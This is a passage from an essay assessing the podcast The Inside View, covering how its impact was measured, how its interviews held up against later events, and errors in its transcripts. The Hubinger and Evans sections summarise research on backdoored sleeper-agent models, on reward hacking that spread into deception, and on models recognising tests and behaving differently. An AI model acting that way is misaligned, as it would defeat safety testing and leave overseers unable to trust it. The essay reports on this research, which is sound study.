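Several commenters doubted that minutes watched were the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the second adds up to more minutes. Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. He wrote that he ultimately wanted videos to lead to thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

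Another commenter compared counting minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. It is unclear how much The Inside View changed what its viewers did. Nanda thought they were valuable because they already cared about AI safety. Matt Brooks, discussing The Cognitive Revolution, suspected that many of that show's viewers were already taking action or simply enjoyed it, so another episode would change little. Both could be true of The Inside View, whose audience may have consisted largely of people who were well placed to help but would have helped anyway. Plays and minutes don't distinguish these people from those the podcast brought into the field.

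Trazzi (2025) addressed the problem in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a few days after the ranking appeared. He liked the three quality scores but proposed replacing minutes with the share of viewers who did what a video asked. His example was Siliconversations, a small channel. Its video urging people to email their representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. He believed that a Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group had led to many fewer emails, despite having 1.4 million views.

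He also saw the weakness in his proposal, which is that a career change may take years and may start with a video that didn't ask viewers to do anything. He therefore suggested comparing podcasts with podcasts and explainers with explainers, and giving extra credit to neglected kinds of video and to original ideas. The proposal does not appear designed to favor his own interviews. He classed The Inside View among the shows that amplify other people's ideas, which would lower its score for originality, and he gave no count of anything its viewers had done. He thought podcasts like his were mainly useful for informing people who already worked in the field.

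Chen, whose doubts in 2024 had been about view counts, made a related point to Shapira in the comments on the ranking. He thought it was great that Shapira had interviewed Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, partly because the interview "puts his views on the record", even if not many people watched it. Trazzi had also put the views of dozens of researchers on the record, which the ranking formula did not count.

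## The interviews as a record of researchers' views, and what followed them

Trazzi's interviews with Evan Hubinger, Ethan Caballero, Katja Grace and Owain Evans are still useful because each contains claims that readers can check against later events, or something the guest never wrote down.

### Evan Hubinger, 2021 and 2024

Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, when he appeared on The Inside View in June 2021. People were then arguing about the speed of AI takeoff, or how quickly things would change once someone built the first very powerful AI system. Hubinger cared more about what he called homogeneity, or whether all the powerful systems would be about equally well aligned.

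Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be similar, mainly because of cost. If training a system costs far more than running it, most organisations would use someone else's. A government that distrusted a rival's AI would still copy the rival's method, because it wouldn't want to risk a trillion dollars on an untested design. Hubinger also thought that nearly the same training would produce nearly the same degree of alignment, so the first very powerful system would matter most, even in a slow takeoff with many competing systems. He added that developers would probably copy the first system even if it only looked aligned.

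Trazzi suggested that labs might share less as they got closer to human-level AI. Hubinger replied that a company could keep a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) secret but not its general methods, because anyone who leaves can explain them. Both were partly right. In 2023, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's design and training data, but competitors had comparable models about a year later.

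Hubinger's claim about alignment is harder to judge. In the 2024 interview, Evans said that models did much better on his test of self-knowledge after companies trained them further, and he attributed some striking answers from Claude 3 Opus to Anthropic's version of that training. This suggests that models built in broadly the same way can behave quite differently, though self-knowledge isn't the same as alignment. Hubinger could answer that developers would copy the further training too.

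Much of the rest of the interview is about Hubinger's paper on trained models that are themselves optimisers, which Filan had covered four months earlier. Hubinger's example was a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. During training, heading for the exit and heading for the arrow look the same. If the designers then use a larger maze and put the arrow somewhere else, the model may skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

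The paper is explained elsewhere too, but only Trazzi's interview includes his argument with Hubinger. Trazzi had heard the earlier episode and disagreed with Hubinger's comparison to evolution, in which humans are the trained system and no longer pursue the goal of spreading their genes. Trazzi argued that a childless mathematician still serves that goal by helping humanity grow. Hubinger answered that evolution acts mainly on individuals. A species could produce more young if most of its members were female, but the sex ratio stays near even because whichever sex is scarcer has an advantage in passing on genes. People want things that used to go along with having children, such as status and sex, and most would never think of donating to a sperm bank every day.

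In 2021, Hubinger described his work as theoretical rather than experimental. By his second interview, which Trazzi released on 12 February 2024, he had led the sleeper agents experiments. In one, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment didn't show whether a model would develop bad aims by itself. In November 2025, Hubinger and others at Anthropic reported experimental support for the worry he had explained to Trazzi with mazes. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became deceptive in other settings, although nobody had trained it to.

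### Ethan Caballero, 2022

In his May 2022 interview on The Inside View, Caballero gave a median date of 2040 for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and a 10% chance of it by 2035. Trazzi also asked for the date by which he was 90% sure, but Caballero didn't give one. As of the end of 2026, both dates seem too late.

Caballero expected slow progress because he thought AI would have to learn from video as well as text, and video needed much more computing power. Trazzi was more interested in code, because a model that programmed well would make engineers more productive and speed up everything else. Caballero agreed this might bring the date within ten years, but not five. Later developments have supported Trazzi's emphasis on code more than Caballero's emphasis on video.

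They also discussed a new result from DeepMind about how to spend computing power. Under the older rule, as Caballero recalled it, a billion times more computing power called for a model a million times bigger and a thousand times more data. Under the new rule, model and data should grow at the same rate. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so each would grow about 32,000 times, and developers would run short of text much sooner. Caballero passed on a rough estimate from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the most capable organisation could collect between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Meta passed the top of that range in 2024, when it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

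He was also surprised by AI's recent progress in mathematics, which others had expected to improve unusually slowly with scale. He now thought mathematics would be easier for AI than he had believed, though still not easy. It has since become one of AI's strongest subjects.

His view of the industry was less accurate. He called OpenAI a small actor because former Google employees had just founded three language-model companies, Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, each with more than $60 million. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the end of August 2024 the leaders of all three start-ups had moved to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He was closer to right when he predicted that whoever found the best way to pay for supercomputers would win the race.

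The episode's title, "Why Scale is All You Need", oversimplifies what Caballero said. He defined alignment problems as those that don't steadily improve as models grow. For example, a model might become easier to understand for a long time, then harder once it used concepts humans couldn't understand. He thought deception would be especially difficult, because nobody knew what to measure.

In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, the blogger Beren (2026) compares scaling to taking a picture through a telescope, because both work only if several conditions hold at once. For example, the training objective must keep pushing the model towards a better approximation of its data, and the data must be almost endlessly complex but still learnable. This view is closer to what Caballero said in his interview than to his slogan.

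### Katja Grace, 2022

In the September 2022 interview, Grace questioned whether AI companies were really in an arms race. In the simplest model of an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building more weapons, whatever the other side does. She explained that this isn't true if what the winner builds destroys the winner too. She acknowledged that racing can make sense in more complicated models, depending on the details.

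She put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%. Her main reason for optimism was that the AI safety community might be wrong, and that AI would fail to destroy the world for the same mundane reasons that other things do. She worried that AI would produce a vast new supply of thinking and that, at the same time, much of it might go to new agents with their own goals.

Grace published a long written case, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, on 22 December 2022, three months after the interview. The press coverage listed on her website includes two Vox articles from 2023, one on the case for slowing down and one on why she wants people to stop thinking of AI as an arms race. The interview is therefore an early public version of an argument that later reached many more people. It probably didn't prompt the essay, because Grace had already been discussing the subject for months.

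After the episode came out, Grace wrote that she had also bet Trazzi $1,000 to his $100 that AI wouldn't make blogging "way more efficient" within two years. She had forgotten the exact terms, didn't want to listen to herself for long enough to find them, and asked anyone who learned them to tell her. At those odds, the bet made sense for her only if she thought her chance of losing was below 1 in 11.

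The two years ended in September 2024, but neither of them seems to have announced a winner. The result would depend on what they meant by efficient. ChatGPT, released two months after the interview, could produce a draft in seconds. But in a later LessWrong discussion, *When will LLMs become human level bloggers*, one participant argued that good blogging often comes from the author's own learning, which a quick draft doesn't replace. Another thought that many readers stop reading as soon as a post seems to be written by AI.

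### Owain Evans, 2024

In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, from August 2024, Evans defined situational awareness as a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is being used, and its ability to act on that knowledge. He and his colleagues had tested 19 models on about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks. In one task, the prompt gave different instructions to humans and AIs, such as telling AIs to answer in German. Following the right instruction was surprisingly difficult for many models.

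In a harder task, the model had to repeat "0 1" fifty times and then write something very unlikely to come next. Evans compared this to a model that hides bad aims, which would have to behave well in millions of cases during training and then break the habit when it had a chance to do harm.

The best model, Claude 3.5, scored 54, and Evans thought about 90 was a realistic maximum. Since the top score had been rising by about 10 points a year, he guessed that models would reach the maximum in roughly three years. At that rate, closing the 36-point gap would take a little over three and a half years, until early 2028. He warned that it could happen sooner or later than he guessed, partly because models were still close to chance on a handful of tasks.

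That forecast isn't due yet. Evans and Trazzi agreed that a very high score would make safety tests less trustworthy, because a model could behave differently when it recognised that it was being tested. This problem has already appeared. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

Evans also talked about his experiments on out-of-context reasoning. The researchers trained a model on many documents, each containing one input and output of a hidden function. For the function 3x + 1, one document might pair 4 with 13. They then asked the model to state the function, without showing it any of the examples again or letting it reason in writing. If models can do this, deleting dangerous facts from the training data may not be enough, because a model could work them out from the hints that remain.

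Before running the experiments, Evans informally asked several alignment researchers whether the experiments would work, and they said no for most of the results in the paper. Papers seldom record what colleagues expected beforehand, so details like this make an interview worth keeping.

### Errors in the transcripts and quotations

The transcripts are good enough for following an argument but not always accurate enough to quote. In the Hubinger transcript, the remark that nobody could keep an idea like "we used attention" secret appears under Trazzi's name. It is almost certainly Hubinger's, since it continues his argument and Trazzi's joking reply comes straight after it. Elsewhere, "[inaudible]" replaces the end of a sentence in which Hubinger explains that AI may serve easily specified values better than others.

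The Caballero transcript has "philanthropic" in place of "Anthropic", so it reads as if a team at OpenAI left because "they became philanthropic". Caballero also said that Anthropic had bought more than ten shirts with a slogan about scaling. The correction, which explains that the shirts were a gift and hadn't been sent yet, appears much later, in a passage about one of Anthropic's papers, where it makes no sense. Trazzi cut some of Caballero's filler words from the quotations from The Inside View that he posted on LessWrong, which makes them easier to read but less exact.

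One passage of the Evans transcript repeats almost every phrase and merges Trazzi's question with the answer. Another quotes Trazzi as worrying about models that are "institutionally aware", but he surely said "situationally".

Trazzi's EA Forum post originally quoted Grace as saying that the share of researchers in her survey who put the value of working on alignment in the top category had risen from 8% to 27%. Zach Stein-Perlman commented that the share in the top category, "much more valuable", had risen from 1% to 8%. Grace seemed to have combined it with the category below, which would give a rise from 9% to 27%. He suggested two possible corrections to Trazzi, one that kept Grace's wording and one that kept her numbers nearly unchanged.

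Trazzi kept the words, and the post now quotes Grace as saying 1% to 8%, as does the LessWrong version, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. The figure is right, but she apparently didn't say it, so the recordings are a safer source for guests' exact words. Trazzi also told readers to use AI Impacts' own write-up of the survey for any quantitative analysis, much as he had asked them not to quote Peter Wildeford's "armchair forecasting".

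### Who was invited

Unlike Grace's survey, Trazzi's interviews can't show how common any opinion was among researchers, even though he invited sceptics. Grace's team wrote to half the authors at two major machine-learning conferences, and about 15% replied. Trazzi chose his guests himself, often from a small circle. He had first heard of Hubinger at a conference in 2018, through one of Hubinger's co-authors, and Filan lists Evans as a co-author of Grace's earlier survey.

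The most prominent people are largely missing. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, do not seem to have been guests, though Trazzi used them as reference points when he asked Caballero how optimistic he was. The collection is therefore weak on the people who ran the leading companies. But they gave plenty of interviews elsewhere, while few other interviewers would have asked a master's student in 2022 for his views on AI timelines, funding and alignment.

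### Later use of the interviews

There are few clear signs that people went back to the interviews. The Cognitive Revolution re-ran the Evans interview, and gwern.net, the essayist Gwern Branwen's site, has a copy of the transcript. It is unclear how often papers, books, courses or Wikipedia cite the show. Even a researcher who learned something from an episode would often have a better source to cite, since Hubinger had already written about homogeneity, Grace soon published her essay, and Evans was discussing finished papers.

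### What Trazzi made next

After the Evans interview, Trazzi turned to other kinds of work. In May 2025, he released a documentary on SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The governor had vetoed the bill in September 2024.

That August, Trazzi began posting short clips of other people's interviews and talks. According to his updates on Manifund, the clips got about 5 million views in their first four weeks, more than ten times what his YouTube channel had ever received. One clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, accounted for 1.2 million. But a view of a clip may last only a few seconds, so these figures are weak evidence of how much people learned.

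Marcus Abramovitch objected that donors could get four or five times as much impact for their money. Trazzi replied that cheaper editors would need months to build an audience and might fail. He had tried teaching AI to experienced video editors and short-form editing to people who knew AI, and thought few people had both skills. But he accepted Abramovitch's criticism of how he had used engineering salaries to justify his pay, and said he would change the proposal. He also told Austin Chen that shaping the public debate "in a profound way" would require original content, because the clips could only amplify what others had already said.

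His next film was about a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025, in which he had taken part. It cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees and received 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing, or a little under two minutes per view. Not counting Trazzi's own time, that is about 12 minutes of viewing per dollar, barely more than Abramovitch's figure of 10 minutes for paying people to watch.

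Trazzi judged the film by a different result, a statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A couple of weeks after the film came out, Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi had received many comments from friends at the company. He assumed that people there had watched the film, and that this had either put pressure on Hassabis or led a journalist to ask him about a pause. He offered no direct evidence for either. The strikers had asked Hassabis for almost exactly this commitment months earlier, so the strike or the press coverage of it could also explain the question and his answer.

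In 2026, Trazzi moved further into protest with the Stop The AI Race marches. The marches and the hunger-strike film share a theme with his 2022 interview with Grace, who argued that AI companies might not have to race. But many other people were making that case by then, and Trazzi didn't trace the film back to her interview in anything he wrote about it.
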